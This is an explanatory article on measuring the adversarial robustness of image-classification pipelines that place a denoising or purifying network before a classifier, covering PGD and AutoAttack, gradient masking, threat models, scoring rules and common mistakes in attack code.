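# Measuring the robustness of a preprocessing network and classifier attacked as one model

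## A preprocessing network in front of a classifier, and how such a pipeline is attacked

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model mislabel it. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Some defences try to remove the change with a preprocessing network, which cleans the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Researchers test these defences by attacking them and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The result depends heavily on how the attack handles the preprocessing network, because an attack that handles it badly will make a weak defence look strong.

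### Adversarial examples, budgets and accuracy

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why tiny changes to an input can make a model misclassify it. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Raising each input by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. An image has thousands of input values, so the increase can be large even when ε is small. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same approach to work, and used it to develop the fast gradient sign method. This one-step attack moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss, the error score that training minimises. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from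 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, a simple classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered images.

An attack needs some limit, since swapping a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog proves nothing. The limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make to the original input. If δ is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, the two usual ways to measure it are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

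Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every value by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can spread it thinly or concentrate it on a few pixels. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tests models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

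Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack within a given budget, and the figure means little unless the attack and budget are stated. Images that the attack causes the model to mislabel are certainly vulnerable, but a better attack might succeed on others, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

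### The pipeline and its front ends

Here g is the preprocessing network, or front end, and f is the classifier, which assigns the label. Together they form the pipeline f(g(x)), a single function of the original image x. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this notation. The budget ε limits the change to x, but g may make that change larger or smaller.

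The simplest kind of front end is a feed-forward denoiser, which cleans the image in one pass. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, used a U-Net, a network that compresses an image into coarse features and rebuilds it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. They found that removing most of the noise was not enough, because the classifier's layers amplified what remained. On images attacked without taking the denoiser into account, at the smaller of two perturbation sizes, the U-Net came much closer to the original pixels than a simpler autoencoder did, but the classifier labeled only 20.0% of its outputs correctly, compared with 51.4% of the autoencoder's. They therefore trained the denoiser to make the classifier's internal responses to the denoised image match its responses to the clean image,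 instead of training it to match the clean pixels.

Other front ends, called purifiers, remove adversarial perturbations using a generative model, which is trained to produce images like those in its training data. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the input image x with the closest match it finds among the images a generator G can produce. It searches for a code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², using a fixed number of gradient-descent steps from several random starting points, and passes G(z) to the classifier. This should remove the perturbation if the generator can reproduce ordinary images but not adversarial noise.

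Diffusion purifiers add random noise to an image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*). There must be enough noise to mask the adversarial perturbation, but not so much that it erases the features that identify the object.

Energy-based purifiers use a network that assigns low "energy" to realistic images. The purifier adjusts the input in many small steps toward lower energy, adding a little randomness at each one. In *Stochastic Security* (2020), Hill, Mitchell and Zhu used 1,500 steps per image, after finding that 100 or fewer gave almost no protection.

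Some front ends involve no learning. Athalye and colleagues describe defences that compress the image as a JPEG, reduce the number of colour levels, or crop and rescale it. Another defence resizes the image at random and pads it with zeros, so the attacker cannot know exactly what the classifier will receive. These front ends cause the same difficulties for an attacker as the learned ones, in a simpler form.

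### Why people build them

The main alternative is adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images. It takes more computation than ordinary training and protects mostly against the kind of perturbation used in training. A preprocessing network is meant to avoid both problems. Hill and colleagues wanted to protect existing classifiers that were not robust themselves. Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2022) stress in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* that their diffusion model and classifier are both trained only on clean images, so neither is fitted to a particular perturbation norm or budget.

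That second promise holds better for purifiers than for denoisers in general. Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on 210,000 images attacked with versions of the fast gradient sign method, so it is at least somewhat tied to those attacks. Purification can also lower accuracy on clean images. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, the classifier labelled 95.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly by itself, but 84.1% behind the purifier.

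In the same experiments, the purifier improved robustness, but the measured improvement depended on the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the bare classifier's accuracy fell to zero. With the purifier in front, accuracy was 78.9% on adversarial images computed on the classifier alone. The same pipeline's accuracy fell to 54.9% under an attack that took the purifier into account.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

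The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of robustness testing. It repeats a small version of the fast gradient sign step and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. Applied to the pipeline under an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(g(x^{(k)})),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

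- $x^{(k)}$ is the image after k steps. The attack starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
- $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the pipeline gives to y.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the image. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
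- $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the direction, +1, −1 or 0, for each value.
- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $\Pi$ is the projection. It clips every value to within ε of the original, and then to the valid range from 0 to 1.

With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a pixel value that starts at the original and moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit in four steps. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

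PGD tries to maximize the classifier's loss, but it could get stuck at a local maximum far below the highest one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. This is good evidence for the plain classifiers they studied, but it does not automatically apply to a classifier with a generator or a 1,500-step sampler in front of it.

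Even plain classifiers can defeat ordinary PGD. Croce and Hein traced its failures to two causes, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is almost zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Their response was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that adds momentum and halves its own step size when progress stalls.
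- APGD with the "difference of logits ratio" loss, which compares the raw class scores in a way that does not change if someone multiplies them all by a constant. It aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

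An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. For all but one of 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. On one CIFAR-10 model, changing only APGD's loss from cross-entropy to the other loss reduced the share of correctly labelled images from 89.48% to zero.

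### How the front end shapes the gradient

Three of AutoAttack's four parts, and PGD itself, follow gradients. For a pipeline, the chain rule of calculus fixes what that gradient is:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)=J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The right-hand factor is the gradient of the classifier alone, taken at the cleaned image z = g(x). $J_g(x)$ is the Jacobian of the front end, a table of how fast each output value of g changes with each input value. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by the transpose of this Jacobian gives the gradient with respect to the original pixels. The attacker therefore gets the classifier's gradient only after the front end's Jacobian has transformed it.

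Suppose the preprocessor g rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. No value moves by more than 1/14, so the picture looks much the same. But a rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its Jacobian is zero almost everywhere, and so is the attack's gradient, whatever the classifier. PGD therefore stays at its starting point, and the measured robust accuracy will look excellent even if the classifier is undefended.

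If g consists of many steps, its gradient can become very small or very large, because its Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of all the steps. If each step shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 steps. If each step stretches it by a tenth, it grows almost 14,000-fold. A small gradient still has a sign, so shrinkage alone need not stop an ℓ∞ attack, but numerical error can be larger than the gradient. Long front ends also need a lot of memory to attack, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) observes that evaluators have often used approximate gradients for this reason, and that the approximations can overstate robustness.

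A good front end would also have a Jacobian close to zero. If g really removes small perturbations, its output hardly changes when the attacker perturbs the input slightly, and the gradient is small because there is little to exploit.

### Gradient masking

A model exhibits gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but its gradients do not lead to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes such models as lacking useful gradients, and shows that an attacker can train a substitute model that has them, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original model. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradients as masked if the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples.

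Athalye and colleagues identify three usual causes in the design of a defence:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding, or suffers from numerical instability.
- Random gradients arise when the defence makes random choices at test time, so that the gradient from a single run is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a front end that runs an optimisation loop.

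An attacker can counter each of these by substituting a smooth stand-in for the front end when computing gradients (BPDA), averaging over many random runs (EOT), or rewriting the problem to avoid the optimisation loop. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, accepts only defences with generally non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, according to its documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. These rules exclude many of the front ends described above.

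Masking can also arise unintentionally from training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network trained against one-step attacks can reach a low loss under those attacks in two ways. It may become robust, or its loss surface may become so sharply curved around each image that it misdirects the one-step attack. The second happened to one of their networks. It mislabelled 26.6% of images when attacked through its own gradients, but 36.3% when the perturbations were computed on a different, undefended network. Its gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary network, but they pointed in the wrong direction.

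Either network in the pipeline can mask gradients, by design or through training. If robust accuracy is high when PGD is run through the whole pipeline, the evaluator therefore still has to determine whether the attack failed because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because it could not find one.

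## Deciding what the attacker knows, what it may change and how success is counted

Before running an attack, an evaluator has to decide what the attacker wants, knows and may do. These assumptions form the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. The assumptions about knowledge need particular care in a pipeline, since an attacker may have access to one network but not the other.

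### Four levels of knowledge

| What the attacker has | Common names | What a high robust accuracy supports |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier, but no knowledge of the front end | Classifier-only, oblivious, preprocessor-blind, gray-box | Protection from people who do not suspect a front end |
| The pipeline's answers to queries | Black-box | Protection from the query methods tried, up to the stated number of queries |
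| Both networks, but not the random draws | White-box | Protection as long as the draws stay unpredictable |
| Both networks and the random draws or seed | Deterministic white-box | Protection that does not depend on unpredictability |

Papers use different names for these attackers. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the preprocessor, while some designers of defences have called the same attacker "white-box". Athalye and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker with full access to the classifier and the defence, except for the random choices made at test time. If the preprocessor has no randomness, the last two rows describe the same attacker.

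Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Noise drawn afresh for each image meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every model output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. A trained front end is also a poor secret, since replacing a leaked one means training another.

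### The dispute over classifier-only attacks

Liao and colleagues called their attacks white-box although they computed them without the denoiser, and they conceded in a footnote that the attacks should be called oblivious. Under these attacks, one version of their pipeline labelled 75.2% of ImageNet images correctly at a budget of 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, compared with 76.2% of clean images.

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini replied in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that security against an oblivious attacker, one unaware of the defence, "is not useful". They wrote that many earlier defences already had it and that any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence. Even a black-box attacker normally knows that the defence exists and lacks only its exact parameters. When they ran PGD through both of Liao and colleagues' networks,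 accuracy fell to zero at 4/255. Carlini had helped to define the oblivious attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed against even such a weak attacker. Carlini and colleagues later reported that those who wrote the 2017 work regretted not making this purpose explicit, and asked others to stop citing it in support of such tests.

The practice has continued, though some papers now report both kinds of figure. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained a network to move an adversarial image along a learned path to its clean counterpart. They trained one version on images attacked with PGD, another on images attacked with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), and a third to remove Gaussian noise, which it first adds to the input. For the white-box test they used DiffHammer, an attack designed for random purifiers. On the versions without randomness, it amounts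 to PGD with gradients from a shortened purification process. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, including those for DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues.

| Front end | Clean accuracy | Classifier-only PGD | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.81% | 0.04% | not run |
| FlowPure trained on PGD images | 96.00% | 92.23% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure trained on CW images | 95.96% | 87.33% | 1.11% |
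| FlowPure with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.15), average of 10 runs | 91.61% | 88.21% | 36.39% |
| The same, counting an image as wrong if any of 10 runs mislabels it | 78.18% | 70.51% | 17.57% |
| DiffPure, average of 10 runs | 88.70% | 85.69% | 38.88% |

Of all the purifiers tested, the version trained on PGD images had the highest accuracy under classifier-only PGD and almost the lowest under the white-box attack. Accuracy under a classifier-only attack therefore does not even show which purifiers would best withstand an informed attacker.

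Collaert and colleagues still regard the unaware attacker as more realistic. Many deployed systems use classifiers whose weights are public, and an attacker who has downloaded one may never learn what preprocessing comes before it. They also point out that no purifier they tested gave meaningful protection against an attacker with full gradient access, and they urge researchers to concentrate on attacks that are feasible in practice. Their argument is reasonable for what attackers do today, but it justifies a claim only about people who do not know of the purifier, and that group shrinks once a purifier is published with its code, as FlowPure was. A classifier-only attack is still worth running as a minimum test, because a pipeline that fails it needs no further study.

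### Attackers who can only send queries

An attacker who has neither network can still send images to the pipeline and observe its outputs. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studies attacks that use only the final label. Such an attack usually starts from an image with the wrong label and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Its success is measured by how far the final image is from the original, with a smaller distance meaning a stronger attack. In the paper's leading example, a standard attack fooled an ImageNet classifier with an average ℓ2 change of 3.7. The same attack needed an average change of 28.5 when a preprocessor such as resizing or compression was placed before the classifier.

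That increase occurred mostly because the attack did not account for the preprocessor. The table gives the average ℓ2 change for HopSkipJump, one of the strongest attacks tested, first unmodified and then adapted to each preprocessor.

| Preprocessor | Attack ignores it | Attack uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels (nearest neighbour) | 16.5 | 3.7 |
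| Reduce to 4 bits per colour value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR, a learned denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

JPEG compression appears to make the classifier more than twice as hard to fool when measured with the unmodified attack. But the adapted attack needed a smaller change to fool the classifier with JPEG than the unmodified attack needed without it.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference to changes that the preprocessor discards. In the simplest case, cropping, an attack that does not account for the crop also alters border pixels, which the classifier never receives. If the attack spreads its change evenly, the ℓ2 size should rise by a factor of 256/224, or about 14%, and the measured increases were between 8% and 16%. In the two cases they plotted, the distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unmodified attack never matched the one that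 accounted for the preprocessor.

An attacker can also identify many preprocessors by guessing and testing. The attacker finds two nearly identical images that receive different labels, then alters them in ways that the guessed preprocessor would erase. If both images keep their original labels over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. On publicly hosted models, this took about 50 queries for common resizing settings and 632 on average for an unrestricted range of sizes. The attacker must be able to list the candidate preprocessors, so this method would not recover the weights of a private purifier.

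The denoiser's 10.5 may still be too high, because part of the method assumes that processing an image twice has the same effect as processing it once, which is false for SwinIR. Query attacks also work poorly on random models, which Carlini and colleagues named as the most common kind on which attacks without gradients fail. A high score under query attacks alone is therefore weak evidence that a random purifier is robust, even if the query attack is a better one.

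### Whether the attacker knows the random draws

When a purifier adds random noise, whether the attacker knows the noise drawn at test time can change the measured robust accuracy more than a better attack does. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. When the test used different random draws from those used to compute the attack, robust accuracy was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% when PGD averaged its gradient over many runs. When the attack and the test used the same draws, robust accuracy was 23.7%.

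Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, also tested attackers with partial knowledge. A diffusion purifier may draw noise both when it corrupts the image and when it cleans it. One purifier that did so kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the noise from the corrupting stage, but lost most of it when the attacker knew the noise from both stages. A second purifier drew noise only in the corrupting stage and lost almost all of its robustness when the attacker knew that noise.

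Liu and Wei treat the robustness measured when the attacker knows the random draws as the purifier's genuine robustness, and any extra robustness measured without that knowledge as gradient masking caused by randomness. But fresh noise passes both tests for a legitimate secret, and an attacker who cannot predict it does face a harder task. Whether the lower figure, measured with known draws, describes a realistic attack depends on the deployment. Liu and colleagues note that it does if the attacker knows the seed of the random number generator. Evaluators should state whether they assume an attacker who knows the draws.

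In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) propose avoiding the choice by fixing the seed in the deployed defence as well. This makes the defence easier to test and stops attackers from resubmitting the same image until a random draw lets the attack succeed. They measured 67% robust accuracy for DiffPure with one fixed seed, compared with 88% for the original, randomised version. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness did not come from randomness, which is hard to reconcile with the later figure of 23.7%. The 67% is probably too high, because they used the attack from the original DiffPure evaluation, which later work found too weak.

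### The budget applies to the original image

An image x′ is an adversarial example for the pipeline if

$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(g(x'))\neq y.$$

Nothing limits the distance between the cleaned image g(x′) and the original. In one experiment by Liu and Wei, the attacked images differed from the originals by at most 0.031 (the usual 8/255) in any pixel value. After purification, the largest difference averaged 0.316, about ten times the budget, mostly because of noise the purifier itself added. An evaluator who applied the limit to the cleaned image would reject valid attacks.

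The opposite mistake is to run PGD on the cleaned image, within ε of g(x). This measures the classifier's robustness around g(x), but the front end may map no permitted input to the image PGD finds. Sitawarin and colleagues address this in one of their attacks with a recovery step. After fooling the classifier with a resized image, they search for the full-size image that shrinks to exactly that image and is closest to the original, then measure the change between the two full-size images.

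The threat model can reasonably limit queries, because the defender can count and refuse them, but the defender has no such control over computation on the attacker's own machines. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet images with 200 PGD steps, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and suggested that this much computation also burdens the attacker. But it works out to about 1.3 hours per image on one card, so the burden falls mainly on the evaluator, who has to attack hundreds of images, while an attacker may need only one.

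Stopping the attack early to save computation makes the pipeline look more robust than it is. With 20 steps and 10 gradients per step, the same pipeline's robust accuracy was 46.9%, and the longer attack reduced it to 35.3%. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. They recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't succeed more often.

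### What counts as a success

Robust accuracy, as defined earlier, is a share of all test images, so images that the pipeline mislabels before the attack lower it. Some papers count only the images that were labeled correctly before the attack. If a pipeline labels 80% of test images correctly before the attack and 40% after it, its robust accuracy is 40% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

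Papers also differ on whether any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label, which is harder, so a pipeline can resist targeted attacks and still be easy to push into some other error. Targeting each wrong label in turn can still be a good way to find any error, because raising the score of one wrong class is a different search from lowering the score of the right one.

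### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Let s(x′, y) be 1 if the pipeline gives x′ the correct label y, and 0 otherwise. For now, suppose the pipeline has no randomness. If A is the set of attacks tried and a(x) is the image that attack a produces from x, then

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} s(x',y)\;\le\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a\in A} s(a(x),y)\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x} s(a(x),y).$$

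The left-hand side is the true robust accuracy, which accounts for every permitted change to every image, while attacks try only some of those changes. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Failed attacks cannot show this, however many there are, so a lower bound requires a proof, which certified accuracy provides.

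Published estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have fallen, as expected from this argument. The original evaluation gave 70.64%, and Liu and Wei cite two later estimates of 46.84% and 45.83%. They also cite 16.8% for an attacker who knows the random draws, but this is a different quantity, not a tighter estimate of the same one.

The middle expression in the formula combines attacks by taking the worst result for each image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend and AutoAttack does. The right-hand side uses only the most successful single attack. Suppose two attacks each fool a pipeline on 40 of 100 images, with 20 images in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the pipeline on 60 images, so the combined robust accuracy is 40%. Even a classifier-only attack can contribute, since any altered image within the budget is a valid test of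 the pipeline. Combining attacks needs more care when the pipeline is random, because repeated attempts can also succeed by luck.

### Sampling error

Attacks on large purifiers are slow, so evaluators often use a small part of the test set. If they choose n images at random and measure a robust accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is widest at p = 0.5, where it is 12.7 percentage points for 60 images, 4.3 for 512 and 1.0 for 10,000. A result of 50% on 60 images is compatible with a true rate of about 37% to 63%.

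Collaert and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for their classifier-only attacks and 512 for the white-box attack. The fall from 92.23% to 1.17% is far too large to be sampling error. DiffPure's 2.5-point lead over FlowPure with σ = 0.15 is within the margin of error for a single set of 512 images. They averaged three runs, which helps if each run drew new images. Comparing two defences on the same images also helps, because images on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference between them.

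This margin accounts only for error from the choice of images. That error can make the measured robustness too high or too low, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A weak attack always overestimates robustness, and running it on all 10,000 images would make the estimate more precise without correcting this.

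## Running projected gradient descent through both networks

A differentiable, deterministic front end, such as a feed-forward denoiser, is the easiest kind to attack. An attacker who has both networks can treat them as one longer network and run ordinary PGD on it. The attack takes only a few lines of code, but a mistake in almost any of them makes the pipeline look more robust than it is, often without causing an error message.

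### A pipeline with two input values

A small example shows why the gradient has to pass through the front end. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so a negative margin means an error. Suppose the classifier's margin is

$$m(z)=z_1+4z_2,$$

and the front end sets the second coordinate to zero, so the pipeline's margin is simply x₁. The original input is x = (0.3, 0.05), the ℓ2 budget is 0.35, and the coordinates can take any value.

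The classifier's own gradient is (1, 4), which has length √17. The classifier-only attack moves the input by the whole budget against this gradient:

$$x'=(0.3,\,0.05)-\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{17}}\,(1,\,4)\approx(0.215,\,-0.290).$$

Most of the change is in x₂, which the front end erases. By the chain rule, the pipeline's gradient is (1, 0), so the end-to-end attack moves only x₁ and reaches (−0.05, 0.05).

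| Input | Margin of the classifier alone | Margin of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After the classifier-only attack | −0.943 | 0.215 |
| After the end-to-end attack | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Each attack fools only the model it was computed on. The front end does help, since an ℓ2 change of 0.121 fools the bare classifier, while fooling the pipeline takes a change of 0.3. But an attack computed on the classifier alone needs a change of 1.24 to fool the pipeline, so an evaluator who relied on it would report a tenfold improvement when the real one is about 2.5-fold.

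### The procedure

For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack is:

```
F(x) = f(g(x)), both networks in evaluation mode, weights frozen

for each test image x with correct label y:
    best = x
    for each restart:
        x' = project(x + random offset)
        for each step:
            d  = gradient of L(F(x'), y) with respect to x'
            x' = project(x' + α · sign(d))
            if margin(F(x'), y) < margin(F(best), y):
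                best = x'
    save best

robust accuracy = share of saved images that the
                  original pipeline labels correctly
```

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) wrote out a similar general algorithm and matched common failures to its steps. They then reran several published evaluations known to be wrong, using 100 test images for each, to see which step had failed.

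#### Joining the networks

F has to start from the original pixels and include everything the real system does to them, such as resizing. Normalisation needs particular care. Many classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the evaluator applies a budget of 8/255 after the division, the attack can change the original pixels by only 2/255.

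Freezing the weights ensures that the attack changes only the image. Evaluation mode is a separate setting that turns off dropout (the random disabling of parts of a network during training) and makes batch normalisation use fixed averages. Without it, an image's predicted label can depend on the other images in the batch. The gradient can still reach the input under both settings, but switching off gradient tracking blocks it. Programmers often switch off tracking when they run a finished denoiser, to save memory.

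The result is a detached tensor, an array of numbers with no record of how the program computed it, so backpropagation cannot continue past it. If the program detaches the front end's entire output, the software usually reports an error. An evaluator may avoid this error by taking the gradient with respect to the cleaned image, but that leaves the front end out of the gradient.

Some denoisers can produce the same fault without raising an error. The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues predicts the noise d(x) and outputs x − d(x). If the program detaches d(x), a gradient still reaches the input through the x term, but it is computed as if the denoiser returned its input unchanged. The front end in the two-value example can also be written as a subtraction, x − (0, x₂). Detaching the subtracted part changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1, 4), and the attack again stops at a margin of 0.215.

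Saving the cleaned image as an ordinary image file between the networks rounds its values, which removes the gradient. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 blocks the gradient only for values that the front end has pushed outside that range, so the attack may still run with less information. Pintor and colleagues flag any image whose gradient is zero or cannot be computed. The evaluator should remove rounding that comes only from the test code. If the deployed system also rounds, the attack needs a substitute gradient, and the final scoring must include the rounding.

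#### Choosing the loss and the steps

Cross-entropy is the usual loss, but its gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. Pintor and colleagues reproduced this problem on a classifier that defensive distillation had made extremely confident. The classifier's robust accuracy under PGD was 95% when the loss used the output probabilities and 1% when it used the raw scores.

The choice of loss also matters on more ordinary models. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 models with several step sizes, with and without momentum. The version that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy used momentum and a step size of ε/4. Its average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a margin-based loss. The difference of logits ratio gave almost the same average as the margin-based loss, but was less likely to fail badly on a particular model. Trying two losses and keeping the worse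 result for each image is a precaution that takes little compute.

The steps must be large and numerous enough to use the whole budget. The published evaluation of one defence in Pintor and colleagues' study, an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks, used 10 steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031. Ten steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.030, so an attack that starts at the original image cannot reach the edge of the budget. Robust accuracy was 48% in this test and 0% after 100 steps.

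Using the raw gradient instead of its sign can also weaken the attack, because a small gradient then produces a tiny step. The risk is greater when a front end shrinks the gradient. Pintor and colleagues found this problem in the evaluation of a defence that detects adversarial images. Restoring the sign and increasing the number of steps from 50 to 100 reduced robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a budget of 8/255 to converge in fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, but they mention cases that needed a million. The evaluator therefore has to check convergence on the pipeline being tested. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and flag the attack as unfinished if the last 10 steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. Restarts help in case one starting point leads to a poor local optimum, and Carlini and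 colleagues report that at least 10 random starts have worked well.

#### Saving and scoring the images

PGD can find an adversarial image and then step away from it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. On one defence with very noisy gradients, this hid successful attacks on 23% of the test images. The pseudocode avoids this by saving the image with the lowest margin. It compares margins rather than losses because the pipeline may still correctly label the image with the highest cross-entropy.

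The last step is to run the saved images through the original pipeline. The attacked version may differ from it, for instance because the evaluator removed a rounding step, and an image succeeds only if it works against the original. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to publish a one-line script that runs the full defence on an image, which is also convenient for this check.

Some attack programs return the original image if they find no adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues point out that AutoAttack does this, and that it distorts results when the evaluator computes the attack on one model and tests it on another. An altered image that failed against the attacked model might have fooled the original pipeline, but the program discards it.

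### Checking the gradient with finite differences

Many of these faults produce a wrong gradient with no error message. The simplest check on any derivative, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finite-Difference Approximations*, is to change the input slightly and measure how much the output changes. For a random direction v of length 1 and a small number h, the two sides of

$$\frac{L(F(x+hv),y)-L(F(x-hv),y)}{2h}\;\approx\; v\cdot\nabla_x L(F(x),y)$$

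should nearly agree. The left side needs only two forward runs of the pipeline, so a detached tensor cannot affect it. The right side uses the gradient that PGD would follow.

Suppose a detached tensor has produced the gradient (1, 4) in the two-value example, with the margin in place of the loss. The check reveals the error along the direction (0, 1), where the left side is 0 and the right side is 4, but not along (1, 0), where both sides are 1. The evaluator should therefore use several random directions, each of which changes every pixel, and repeat the check on several images.

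The machine-learning library PyTorch includes a function called gradcheck for checking gradients. According to PyTorch's documentation, gradcheck computes the full Jacobian once by backpropagation and once by finite differences, then compares the two. Its default settings assume double-precision numbers. The check will probably fail at lower precision, because finite differences subtract two nearly equal losses, leaving mostly rounding error. The check is also slow for large inputs. In a forum thread titled *Gradients are different on single and double precision*, a user describes checking only a few randomly chosen input values instead.

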